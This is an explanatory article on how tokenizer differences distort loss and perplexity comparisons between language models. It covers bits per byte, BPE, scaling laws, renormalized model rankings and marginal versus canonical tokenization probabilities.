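# How tokenization and normalization choices distort loss comparisons between language models

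## What loss is and what it is measured in

A language model is a program that predicts text, and its loss measures how badly it does so, with a lower loss meaning better prediction. Developers watch loss during training, use it to compare designs, and extrapolate it to estimate how good a larger model will be before they pay to build it. But the loss also depends on the unit it is measured in. A model predicts text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes, and developers usually publish the average loss per token. A fixed procedure called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and different models come with different tokenizers.

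Two models from Meta show the trouble this causes. In *any4*, a paper on storing a model's weights in fewer bits, Elhoushi and Johnson (2025) measured Llama 2 7B and its successor, Llama 3 8B, at ordinary precision as a baseline. Llama 3 scored 62.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, against 41.3% for Llama 2, and solved 50.7% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, against 13.6%. But Llama 3 also had higher perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which at face value means it predicts English worse. Its perplexity was 6.14 against 5.47 on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, and 8.93 against 6.97 on C4, a collection of web pages.

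The difference in tokenizers explains much of the puzzle. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports that the newer tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, compared with 3.17 for the older one, so Llama 3 8B has to predict about a quarter more text at each step. Dividing the WikiText-2 losses by these ratios gives Llama 3 8B a loss per character about 14% lower than the older model's. This figure is rough because Meta measured the ratios on its own sample of English, not on WikiText-2. The two models also differ in their training data, and the older one does not always have the better per-token score. Llama 3 8B has a much lower perplexity on Penn Treebank, a set of old newspaper text (10.59 against 20.83), and the two models tie on a sample of code.

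### One token at a time

At each step a language model takes the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can use. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the whole text:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T) = p(x_1)\; p(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots p(x_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1})$$

The bar means "given". This is the ordinary chain rule of probability, so it involves no approximation. The product gets very small very fast (a page of prose can have a probability with hundreds of zeros after the decimal point), and for that reason everyone works with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Changing the sign makes the result positive, and that is the loss:

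$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the text has probability 1/64. With base-2 logarithms, the losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which total 6 bits and average 2 bits per token. With natural logarithms, the same total is 4.16 nats, since one nat is about 1.44 bits. Training code mostly uses nats, and the compression literature mostly uses bits. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) points out that the choice is harmless because changing the base multiplies every score by the same constant and doesn't change their order.

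Schaeffer and Koyejo point out that the number of bytes in a text is fixed by the text itself, but the number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. When loss is averaged over tokens, the denominator can therefore differ from model to model. For this reason, Schaeffer and Koyejo treat the total loss as a property of a tokenizer-model pair, meaning a model and the tokenizer it came with.

A model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability has a loss of log₂ V bits per token on any text, where V is the size of the vocabulary. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained one family of models on single bytes, with 256 possible symbols, and another on a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Uniform guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per token with the first vocabulary and 15.6 with the second. The second loss is higher only because there are more tokens to choose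 from, and each of those tokens typically covers around four bytes.

### Loss as the length of a file

A loss stated in bits uses the same unit as the size of a computer file. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that no code can store a source's messages in fewer bits, on average, than the source's entropy, which is the average of −log₂ p under the true probabilities. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes how arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, can use any model that predicts the next token to store a text in only slightly more bits than the model's total loss on that text.

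The method divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. It keeps the stretch of the token that occurs, divides it in the same way among the possible second tokens, and repeats this until the end of the text. In the three-token example, the interval shrinks to a width of 1/2, then 1/8, then 1/64. The final width always equals the probability of the text. The compressed file is a binary number inside the final interval, and specifying a number in an interval 1/64 wide takes about six binary digits. A decoder with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the tokens.

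The exact cost is slightly higher than −log₂ p bits. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) gives a bound of −log₂ p + 2 bits, but the two extra bits are added only once for the whole text, so they hardly matter for anything longer than a sentence. The paper splits the expected length into the entropy of the source, which no model can get below, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. A published loss is the sum of the two, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero on any text that is not fully predictable.

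*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) uses code length to score 80 models on text from July 2026 and gives each result as a percentage of the text's original size. With Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, English encyclopedia articles would shrink to 6.98% of their size, or about 0.56 bits per byte. English fiction would shrink to 9.17% and C++ code to 3.16%. The same model's loss therefore varies almost threefold across these texts, so a loss means little unless the text is named. The percentages exclude the size of the model itself. A decoder would also need the model, which at 31 billion parameters would be far larger than the texts.

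### Characters, bytes and how a tokenizer makes tokens

A character is a single letter, digit, punctuation mark or other symbol. Computers store characters as bytes, groups of eight bits with 256 possible values. Nearly all text on the web uses an encoding called UTF-8, which takes one byte for an unaccented English letter, two for an *é* or a Russian letter, three for most Chinese characters and four for most emoji. The word *café* therefore has four characters but five bytes. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite* that a vocabulary containing all 256 byte values can represent any text in any script. Byte-level models read text one byte at a time.

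Most other tokenizers build longer tokens, commonly by byte-pair encoding (BPE). Philip Gage published it in 1994 as a way of compressing data, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to splitting words. The procedure counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary has the size its designer wants. Here it is on a sample of three words, *ban*, *banana* and *bandana*, starting from the letters a, b, d and n:

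| Step | Pair joined | The sample afterwards | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | b·a·n, b·a·n·a·n·a, b·a·n·d·a·n·a | 16 |
| First merge | a + n (occurs 5 times) | b·an, b·an·an·a, b·an·d·an·a | 11 |
| Second merge | b + an (occurs 3 times) | ban, ban·an·a, ban·d·an·a | 8 |

Each merge adds one entry, so the vocabulary has grown from four to six. Building a real tokenizer takes tens or hundreds of thousands of merges on a large sample of text. Its designers then freeze the list, and the tokenizer applies those merges in the same order to any new text. Merges usually don't cross word boundaries, so under most tokenizers "New York" cannot become one token, however often it occurs.

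Suppose a model needs 24 bits for these three words, however the tokenizer splits them. That is 1.5 bits per token before any merge, 2.2 after the first and 3 after the second. The average doubles although the predictions are equally good. Wang and colleagues state the general rule that, for a given source of text, every deterministic and reversible tokenization preserves the total entropy, so a finer split spreads the same information over more tokens. The spread is uneven. For example, the last two letters are easy to predict after *banda*. In Wang and colleagues' byte-level models, a great many bytes have close to zero loss, and the large losses cluster near the boundaries of word-like chunks.

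Tokenizers differ widely in bytes per token, the average amount of text that one token covers. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that were alike except for their tokenizers, whose vocabularies ran from 259 entries to more than 256,000. Each model was trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Those tokens covered roughly 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer, 278 gigabytes with Comma's and 471 gigabytes with Gemma-2's. Bytes per token thus ranged from 1 to 4.7 across the models. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports 4.57 for one popular BPE tokenizer.

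The unit can also change between one company's models. Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude Opus 4.7's updated tokenizer can turn the same input into up to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content.

### Held-out text and base models

A model may have a low loss on a text only because it saw that text in training. Researchers therefore measure loss on held-out text, which they exclude from training. Wang and colleagues could do this because they trained their own models. Outsiders cannot exclude text from a company's training data, so Tan and colleagues collected newly published text instead, 500 samples in each of 14 categories. They acknowledge that a recent publication date does not guarantee that a text is new to a model.

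Loss comparisons also mostly concern base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. Meta's Llama Team describes pretraining as the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and post-training as the stage in which developers tune it to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people prefer. Because post-training rewards good answers rather than accurate continuations of arbitrary web pages, it changes the probabilities used to compute loss. Base models follow instructions poorly, as Tan and colleagues note, so task-based tests can hide what they are able to do. Measuring loss avoids this problem because it requires no instructions.

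### Scaling laws and training compute

Loss falls rather smoothly as models get larger and train on more text, and researchers describe the fall with fitted formulas called scaling laws. The best-known form comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The term with N shrinks as the model grows, and the term with D shrinks as the data grow. E is the irreducible loss, which remains even when N and D are very large. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the constants from the original fit to more than 400 models: A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test their conclusions, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion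 training tokens. For Chinchilla, the two shrinking terms are about 0.08 and 0.16, so the fit puts its loss only about a quarter of a nat per token above E. The WikiText-2 gap between the two Llama models was about half as large, at 0.12 nats per token, and favored the older model.

The formula's main use is to divide a fixed budget of computation between a larger model and more data. One counts that budget in FLOP, single floating-point operations, and the usual estimate for training is

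$$C \approx 6ND$$

The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make the prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters during training. The estimate reproduces published figures. For the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Llama Team report 3.8 × 10²⁵. Using the same kind of accounting, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that Gopher, an earlier model, should have been a quarter of the size and trained on four times as many tokens. Chinchilla was trained that way and outperformed Gopher.

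D counts tokens in both formulas. If a developer replaces a tokenizer that averages four bytes per token with a byte-level one, D becomes four times as large for the same text, and a model of the same size needs about four times the compute to process it. Wang and colleagues, who had to compare byte-level models with models that use longer tokens, wrote their scaling law with training data measured in bytes and loss in bits per byte.

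## Loss per token, per word, per character and per byte

Researchers calculate loss per token, per word, per character or per byte by dividing the total loss over a text by the corresponding count. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024), a programming tutorial, uses GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, to score a two-sentence passage about unicorns in the Andes. The total loss was 197.2 bits over 47 predictions, one for each of the 46 text tokens and one for the end-of-text marker. The passage has 36 words and 231 one-byte characters.

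| Unit | Count | Bits per unit | Perplexity per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 47 | 4.20 | 18.3 |
| Word | 36 | 5.48 | 44.6 |
| Character | 231 | 0.85 | 1.8 |
| Byte | 231 | 0.85 | 1.8 |

The values in the last column all describe the same model, but a reader who saw only that column might think they described three different ones. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* warns against this mistake because a character-level model can have a much lower perplexity than a word-level one without being better.

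Published figures often omit the unit. The GPT-2 results that Skeptric reproduces include a per-word perplexity of 18.34 on WikiText-2 for the largest model. Skeptric points out that Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* averages over tokens on the same dataset. The perplexities of 5.47 and 6.14 for the two Llama models are also per token, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-2's 18.34, although all three are usually labeled "WikiText-2 perplexity".

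### Converting one measure into another

Let L be the total loss in nats, N the number of tokens, B the number of bytes, and ℓ = L/N the average loss per token. Then bits per byte (BPB) is

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{L}{B \ln 2} = \frac{N}{B} \times \frac{\ell}{\ln 2}$$

Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits, and N/B is the number of tokens per byte. For the unicorn passage, ℓ is 2.909 nats and N/B is 47/231, which gives 0.854 bits per byte. The Skeptric tutorial gives 0.104, about eight times too low, because it divides by the eight bits in a byte although the loss is already in bits. The error is easy to catch because 0.104 bits per byte would mean that a 2019 model could compress English prose to 1.3% of its size.

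Replacing B with the number of characters C gives bits per character (BPC). If a paper publishes only a perplexity, PPL, its natural logarithm is ℓ, and the same formulas apply. Perplexity itself converts by a power. With W words in the text, the perplexity per word is

$$e^{L/W} = \text{PPL}^{\,N/W}$$

and 18.3 raised to the power 47/36 is indeed 44.6.

The ratio N/B must be computed on the same text as the loss. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) introduced a collection of 825 gibibytes of mostly English text, on which GPT-2's tokenizer averages 0.293 tokens per byte, or 3.4 bytes per token. The ratio varies widely among the collection's 22 parts. Tokens cover fewer bytes in computer code, mathematics and the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament than in ordinary English prose, which resembles the text used to build the tokenizer. The unicorn passage has only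 about 0.2 tokens per byte. Converting its loss with the average for the whole collection would give 1.23 bits per byte instead of 0.85, an error larger than most differences between competing models.

Averaging scores across tokens can also go wrong if the average ignores token length. Wang and colleagues compute bits per byte for each token by dividing its loss by its length in bytes, then weight each score by that length when they average them. Without the weights, a one-byte comma would count as much as a ten-byte word, and the average would not equal the total loss divided by the total bytes.

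### Why shorter tokens lower perplexity

GPT-2's tokenizer splits *unicorns* into two tokens, *unic* and *orns*. At the word's first appearance, the model assigned *unic* a probability of 0.04%, a loss of 11.4 bits. It then assigned *orns* a probability of 99.96%, a loss of almost zero, because hardly anything else can follow *unic*. The loss for the whole word is therefore 11.4 bits, but the average loss per token is 5.7 bits.

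The tokenizer split four words in this passage: *unicorns* twice, *unexplored* and *Andes*. Together, their second halves account for about 0.2 of the 197 bits of total loss. Suppose a different tokenizer had kept these words whole and the model had given each one the same probability. The total loss would have been the same, but averaged over 43 predictions instead of 47, and the perplexity would have been 24.0 instead of 18.3. The easily predicted second halves lower the average loss per token without making the passage more predictable.

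If two models have the same total loss on a text but one's tokenizer produces k times as many tokens, that model's perplexity is the other's raised to the power 1/k. Doubling the number of tokens takes the square root, so a perplexity of 18.3 would become 4.3. This drop comes only from dividing the same loss by more tokens. In practice, changing the tokenizer also changes what a model learns in training, which can raise or lower the total loss. A fair comparison should remove the effect of the token count but keep the change in total loss.

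### Eighteen models on one text

Taylor and McCoy measured how much the denominator matters among models that people actually use. They ran 18 base models from five families on WikiText-2 and expressed every result in the tokens of one reference tokenizer, Llama 3's. If model B cuts the text into n_B tokens and the reference tokenizer cuts it into n_A, model B's total loss is n_B × ln PPL_B. Spreading that total over n_A tokens and taking the exponential gives

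$$\text{normalized PPL}_B = \exp\!\left(\frac{n_B \ln \text{PPL}_B}{n_A}\right) = \text{PPL}_B^{\;n_B/n_A}$$

Llama 3's tokenizer cut WikiText-2 into 288,768 tokens. Llama 4's produced 0.2% fewer. The others all produced more: 2.1% more for Google's Gemma models, 3.5% for Alibaba's Qwen, 5.7% for DeepSeek and 13.8% for Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. The last of these differences was large enough to change a ranking. By raw perplexity Mixtral 8x7B beat Gemma 3 27B comfortably, and after normalization it lost narrowly:

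| | Mixtral 8x7B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity per token | 4.104 | 4.740 |
| Loss per token, in nats | 1.412 | 1.556 |
| Tokens in the text | 328,704 | 294,912 |
| Total loss, in nats | about 464,100 | about 458,900 |
| Total loss ÷ 288,768 | 1.607 | 1.589 |
| Normalized perplexity | 4.989 | 4.899 |

Mixtral's loss per token was 9% lower than Gemma's, but it had to predict 11% more tokens for the same articles, so its total loss was about 1% higher.

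A gap of 1% is small enough for details of the test to matter. Taylor and McCoy ran the models with eight-bit weights, but this probably made little difference, because perplexity changed by only 0.1% when they repeated one test at sixteen bits. Context may have mattered more. Every token count except Llama 4's is an exact multiple of 512, which suggests that the software scored the text in blocks of 512 tokens. If so, a block of Mixtral's shorter tokens covered about 10% less text than a block of Gemma's, and Mixtral had less context for its predictions. Some of the models may also have memorized parts of WikiText-2. It is safest to conclude that the two models are close to level on this text, although raw perplexity gave Mixtral a lead of 13%.

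Taylor and McCoy's largest correction, a 21.6% increase in perplexity, was also for Mixtral 8x7B. The correction to loss is exactly 13.8%, the same as the difference in token counts, but the perplexity figure is larger because perplexity is the exponential of loss. The same tokenizer also produces larger perplexity corrections for weaker models. Correcting for Qwen's 3.5% extra tokens raised the perplexity of the smallest Qwen model by 9.8% and that of the best one by 6.7%. Loss is therefore the better scale for describing how much a tokenizer distorts a comparison.

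Normalization reversed four of the 153 pairs among the 18 models. Besides the Mixtral case, Llama 3.1 8B overtook Qwen 3 30B-A3B (Llama's perplexity stayed at 6.404 while Qwen's rose from 6.256 to 6.676), Llama 3.2 1B overtook Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and Llama 4 Scout overtook Qwen 2.5 3B. The models in each pair came from different families and were adjacent in the raw ranking. Normalization did not explain the strangest result. Llama 4 Scout, which uses about 17 billion of its 109 billion parameters for each token, had a normalized perplexity of 8.81, worse than the 8.08 of Llama 3.2 3B. The two models' tokenizers cut the text into almost the same number of tokens, so the difference must have another cause.

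The choice of Llama 3 as the reference affects the numbers but not the order, because every model's total is divided by the same count. With Mixtral's tokenizer as the reference, Mixtral 8x7B would stay at 4.104 and Gemma 3 27B would come out at 4.04, still slightly ahead. Bauwens (2024), in *Bits-per-character and its relation to perplexity*, makes the equivalent point that taking the exponential of BPC gives a per-character perplexity and leaves the order of the models unchanged. Any count works if it is the same for every model, but bytes are more practical because anyone can count them without agreeing on a reference tokenizer.

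### From words to bytes

Before tokenizers that split words became standard, researchers used words as the common unit. Most language models predicted whole words from a fixed list, known as a closed vocabulary. NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, an online record of results, describes how researchers prepared Penn Treebank, then a standard test. They lowercased the text, removed the punctuation, replaced numbers with the letter N, kept the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced all others with a single "unknown" token. Because everyone used the same file and vocabulary, every model had the same number of words to predict, and per-word perplexities were comparable.

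Per-word perplexities stopped being comparable when researchers chose their own word lists. Predicting "some unknown word" is easier than predicting which word it is, so a shorter list lowers perplexity. If the list is empty, every word is unknown, and a model that has learned nothing about language reaches a perfect perplexity of 1. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019) called this cheating in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* They were comparing dozens of languages, some of which have far more word forms than English and would have produced many more unknown words. To keep the comparison fair, they used only open-vocabulary models, which have to predict the entire string, and compared total bits on translations of the same sentences.

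Closed vocabularies also had practical faults. In their history of tokenization, *Between words and characters*, Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021) note that an unknown-word token is useless in text generated for people to read. Byte-pair encoding solved this by building rare words from smaller pieces. But once each group had its own set of pieces, different models made different numbers of predictions for the same text.

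In February 2007, someone on a mailing list at the research institute SRI asked how to compare a model that predicts parts of words with one that predicts whole words. Stolcke (2007), in *Perplexity*, replied that perplexities are not comparable when token counts differ, but the log probabilities of the whole text are. In another thread, *OOV calculations*, a user had worked out the same remedy and asked about two models that also had different numbers of unknown words. Total log probabilities are not comparable in that case, because the model with more unknown words leaves more of the text unpredicted.

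The advice did not reach everyone. In *Fair comparisons for generative language models*, Sabrina Mielke, lead author of the language comparison, recalls finding a paper that declined to compare its results with earlier work because the segmentation was different, and starting a blog post in anger. She published the post in April 2019 as *Can you compare perplexity across different segmentations?* Her short answer was "Not immediately", and her long answer was yes, provided that the models have equal denominators and the same support.

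Two losses have equal denominators when both totals are divided by the same count, which can be words, characters or bytes. A model's support is the set of texts to which it gives nonzero probability. A model that can spell out *Noriega* and one that can only predict an unknown word there have different support, and no choice of denominator makes their losses comparable. Differences in support can arise even without closed vocabularies, because some tokenizers alter the text before splitting it. For example, if a tokenizer merges different kinds of blank space, many different originals can produce the same output. Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues point out that the model then predicts something less specific than the original text, which inflates its probabilities.

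When Gao and colleagues proposed the Pile as a test for language models as well as training material, they argued for measuring loss in bits per byte (BPB). They preferred BPB to perplexity because it does not change with the tokenization scheme, and to bits per character (BPC) because it is not always clear what counts as one character in Unicode. An *é*, for instance, can be one Unicode symbol or a plain *e* followed by a separate accent, and a program may count the second version as one character or two, whereas the number of bytes in a given file is unambiguous. On a tenth of the Pile's test text, the largest GPT-2 model scored 1.05 bits per byte and the largest GPT-3 model scored 0.72.

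BPB has since become the usual choice for comparisons across tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo quote eight papers and software projects that recommend it, most from 2024 or later, and several of these call it independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo reject that description because even untrained models get different BPB scores with different tokenizers. BPB does, however, give every model the same denominator. In BPB, Wang and colleagues' byte-level models had lower loss at equal parameter counts, while their models with longer tokens had lower loss at equal training compute.

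### When characters will do as well as bytes

On a single text, BPC and BPB always rank models in the same order. The text has a fixed number of bytes per character, so BPC is BPB multiplied by a constant:

$$\text{BPC} = \frac{B}{C} \times \text{BPB}$$

Bits per character (BPC) and bits per byte (BPB) are nearly equal for plain English prose, and exactly equal for the unicorn passage. Readers can therefore compare one paper's BPC on English text with another's BPB on the same text with almost no adjustment.

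The constant differs between scripts. The word for "children" has four characters and eight bytes in Ukrainian (діти), and three characters and nine bytes in Chinese (孩子们). Suppose a model's total loss is 12 bits on each word. Ukrainian then has the lower loss per character, at 3 bits against 4, but Chinese has the lower loss per byte, at 1.33 bits against 1.5. The two units rank the languages in opposite orders, even though the model predicted both words equally well.

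Bits per character (BPC) and bits per byte (BPB) can rank models differently on the same collection of documents, depending on how the evaluator averages the losses. If the evaluator adds up the losses of all the documents and divides once by the total number of characters or bytes, both units give the same ranking. If the evaluator instead scores each document separately and averages the scores, switching from characters to bytes gives less weight to documents in scripts that need several bytes per character. A model that is strong in Chinese and weak in English could then lead on average BPC and trail on average BPB.

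## The probability of a text and the probability of its tokens

All the losses reported so far follow the convention of scoring only the sequence of tokens that the tokenizer produces for a text, which researchers call the canonical tokenization. But the same vocabulary usually allows many other sequences that spell the same text. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary containing *a*, *b*, *c*, *ab*, *ca* and *cab*, which can spell the string "cab" in four ways: cab, ca·b, c·ab and c·a·b. The number of spellings grows exponentially with the length of the text. Even "Hello, world" has hundreds, as Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*.

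Training data contain only canonical tokenizations, so an ideal model would give all the others a probability of zero. Real models do not, because softmax, the function that turns their output into probabilities, never gives any token exactly zero. A model that generates text freely will therefore sometimes spell a word in a noncanonical way, and the resulting text looks the same. The probability that the model produces a text S is the sum over every tokenization T that spells it:

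$$P(S) = \sum_{T \text{ spells } S} P(T)$$

The marginal probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that decode to it. The reported loss is computed from only one of these, the canonical tokenization. Its probability cannot exceed the sum, so the reported loss is an upper bound on the true loss of the text.

Suppose a model with the vocabulary *a*, *b* and *ab* gives the text "ab" a probability of 0.5 as the single token [ab] and 0.12 as the pair [a][b]. An evaluator who scores only [ab] reports a loss of −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. The text's actual probability is the sum of the two, 0.62, which gives a loss of −log₂ 0.62 = 0.69 bits.

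Researchers disagree about which loss to use. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argue for the marginal loss because it separates the quality of the model from the quality of its tokenizer. Vieira and colleagues regard the probability on noncanonical sequences as a mistake, and would remove it rather than count it toward the text's probability. The canonical loss also has a practical meaning, because a compressor that stores the canonical tokens of "ab" needs 1 bit. Schaeffer and Koyejo define total loss as the canonical loss. They say bits per byte (BPB) gives the same score to any two tokenizer-model pairs that make the same predictions. If "predictions" means the probabilities of texts, that is exactly true only when neither model puts any probability on noncanonical sequences.

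### Estimating the sum

Adding up every tokenization is possible only for very short texts. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, cite a proof that the exact calculation is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method probably does not exist. Most researchers estimate the sum by importance sampling. They draw K tokenizations at random from a proposal distribution Q, which produces only spellings of the text in question. They then divide the model's probability for each one by the chance of drawing it, and average the results:

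$$P(S) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{P(T_k)}{Q(T_k \mid S)}$$

In the example, suppose Q draws [ab] 80% of the time and [a][b] 20% of the time. The ratios are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.12/0.2 = 0.6, and over many draws they average to 0.62, the correct probability of the text. A proposal that drew the two equally often would give ratios of 1 and 0.24. These also average to 0.62 over many draws, but the average of a few draws could be far from it. The ideal proposal draws each tokenization in proportion to the model's own probabilities (here about 81% and 19%), so a single draw gives exactly 0.62.

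With a poor proposal and few samples, the estimated loss tends to be too high because, by Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of a noisy estimate is on average lower than the logarithm of the true value. On German web pages, Cao and Rimell's plain sampling estimate of marginal perplexity was about 207 per word. This was clearly too high, since the canonical tokenization alone gave 194.02 and the true marginal perplexity cannot exceed that. They got sensible results by always including the canonical tokenization, or by summing the probabilities of the 128 tokenizations that the tokenizer rated most likely.

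### How large the gap is

Cao and Rimell trained one model on English news and one on German news. Their tokenizer assigns probabilities to alternative splits, so it could also serve as the proposal. On held-out English news, the perplexity per word fell from 22.62 for the canonical tokenization to 22.56 for the marginal estimate. The gap was wider on text that differed more from the training data. Perplexity fell from 60.22 to 59.71 on Wikipedia and from 179.20 to 175.87 on abstracts of scientific papers, a drop of 1.9%. The largest drop in German was 0.9%, on web pages. The loss fell by only 0.36% on the abstracts and 0.18% on the German web pages.

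The gap is so small partly because a model assigns higher probability to a document that splits each word the same way throughout. In the English news test, a word's average loss was lower when it recurred with the same tokens than at its first appearance, but recurring with different tokens made the loss about six times as high as for a consistent repeat. A noncanonical spelling therefore makes the rest of the document harder to predict, unless every repeat of the word uses the same spelling.

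Chirkova and colleagues wanted a method that works with any tokenizer, including byte-pair encoding (BPE), so they used the language model itself as the proposal. Their program goes through the text roughly word by word. It lists up to 128 ways to split the next word, scores each with the model given the tokens chosen so far, and samples one in proportion to its score. They drew 30 tokenizations for each 800-token sequence and tested a small GPT-2 and BLOOM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. The losses below are in bits per character.

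| Model and text | Canonical loss | Marginal loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 0.942 | 0.939 | 0.30% |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 1.108 | 1.103 | 0.45% |
| GPT-2, Twitter posts | 1.961 | 1.930 | 1.56% |
| GPT-2, White House speeches | 1.023 | 1.003 | 1.99% |
| BLOOM, French | 0.800 | 0.799 | 0.10% |
| BLOOM, White House speeches | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0.23% |
| BLOOM, C++ code | 0.605 | 0.599 | 0.98% |
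| BLOOM, Urdu | 0.879 | 0.870 | 1.00% |
| BLOOM, Basque | 1.243 | 1.227 | 1.31% |
| BLOOM, Twitter posts | 1.789 | 1.765 | 1.32% |

Most of the gap seems to come from a few long, rare words. GPT-2 put more than 99.9% of the probability on the canonical split for 90% of the words in the Wikipedia sample, but less than half on it for 0.7% of them, including *temnospondyls* and *semiaquatic*. The gap also depends on the model. On the speeches, it was almost nine times as large for GPT-2 as for BLOOM.

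### Llama 3 and Gemma 3

Newer models also put probability on noncanonical sequences. Vieira and colleagues estimated Z, the share of a model's freely generated texts that are canonical throughout. Forbidding all noncanonical sequences and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 lowers the loss on every text by −log₂ Z bits. For Llama 3.1 8B the reduction was about 1.4 bits, which implies that Z is about 0.38 and that more than half of the texts the model would generate contain at least one noncanonical split.

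The effect on loss is still small. Llama's average loss fell from 248.2 to 246.8 bits per passage on WikiText, or 0.6%, and from 161.5 to 160.1 bits per sentence on Penn Treebank, or 0.9%. The smallest GPT-2 improved by about the same percentages. Because the reduction is a fixed number of bits per text, it would be a much smaller percentage of a long document's loss. It also differs from Cao and Rimell's gap, which comes from adding up the probabilities of one text's alternative tokenizations.

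Single passages can be far from the average. For a WikiText passage of roughly 170 characters about the actor Robert Boulter, GPT-2 gave the canonical tokenization only 2.7% of the passage's total probability, and three other tokenizations were more likely. They differ from the canonical one mainly in how they split the line breaks and "@-@", which is how WikiText writes hyphens. Scoring only the canonical tokenization adds about 5 bits to the passage's loss.

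Pohl and colleagues examined Llama 2 and Gemma 3. The canonical tokenization again held most of the probability, and much of the rest belonged to sequences that split one of its tokens in two. The researchers therefore summed the probabilities of all these sequences and of a random set of other short tokenizations, drawn without repeats. This sum cannot exceed the text's total probability, so it is a lower bound. Importance sampling with the same number of samples gave an estimate below this bound in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and the task.

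This suggests that some published gaps are too small. It is weaker evidence against Chirkova and colleagues' figures, because their sampler compares complete splits of a word before choosing one, whereas the sampler that Pohl and colleagues tested chose one token at a time. Chirkova and colleagues' estimates were also close to the exact sum on short sentences, where it could be computed. Pohl and colleagues did not report the Gemma 3 gap in bits, but they found that the noncanonical probability was usually worse than the canonical probability for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions. With the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, accuracy on a set of science questions was 93.4% with canonical scoring and 81.1% with the best noncanonical estimate.

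### Predicting the next byte

A tokenized model can mispredict the next byte even if it puts no probability on noncanonical sequences. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, call this tokenization bias. Suppose texts consist only of the letters A and B, and an A is followed by another A 60% of the time. The vocabulary is *A*, *B* and *AA*, and the tokenizer always merges two neighbouring As. In the training data, the token [A] is never followed by another A, because the tokenizer would have written [AA]. Given the one-letter prompt "A", a perfectly trained model therefore gives a second A a probability of zero instead of the correct 60%.

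The information is still in the probability of [AA]. Among texts that start with A, 60% have [AA] as their first token and 40% have [A], so dividing the probability of [AA] by the combined probability of [A] and [AA] gives 60% again. Phan and colleagues' Byte-Token Representation Lemma generalizes this calculation. It states that the probability that a text begins with certain bytes is the sum of the probabilities of those bytes' "cover encodings", which are canonical token sequences that spell the bytes, with the last token allowed to run past the end. In one of their examples, "yummy" has three cover encodings: yum·my, yum·myu and yum·m·yum. Every text that begins with "yummy" starts with exactly one of them, so the sum counts each of these texts once. Prompting a model with only yum·my leaves out the other two encodings.

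The probability of the next byte is this sum for the prompt with the byte added, divided by the sum for the prompt alone. An earlier paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024), also shows how to convert character probabilities to token probabilities. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) likewise converts a tokenized model into a byte-level one, and describes the result as exact except for the probability on invalid token sequences.

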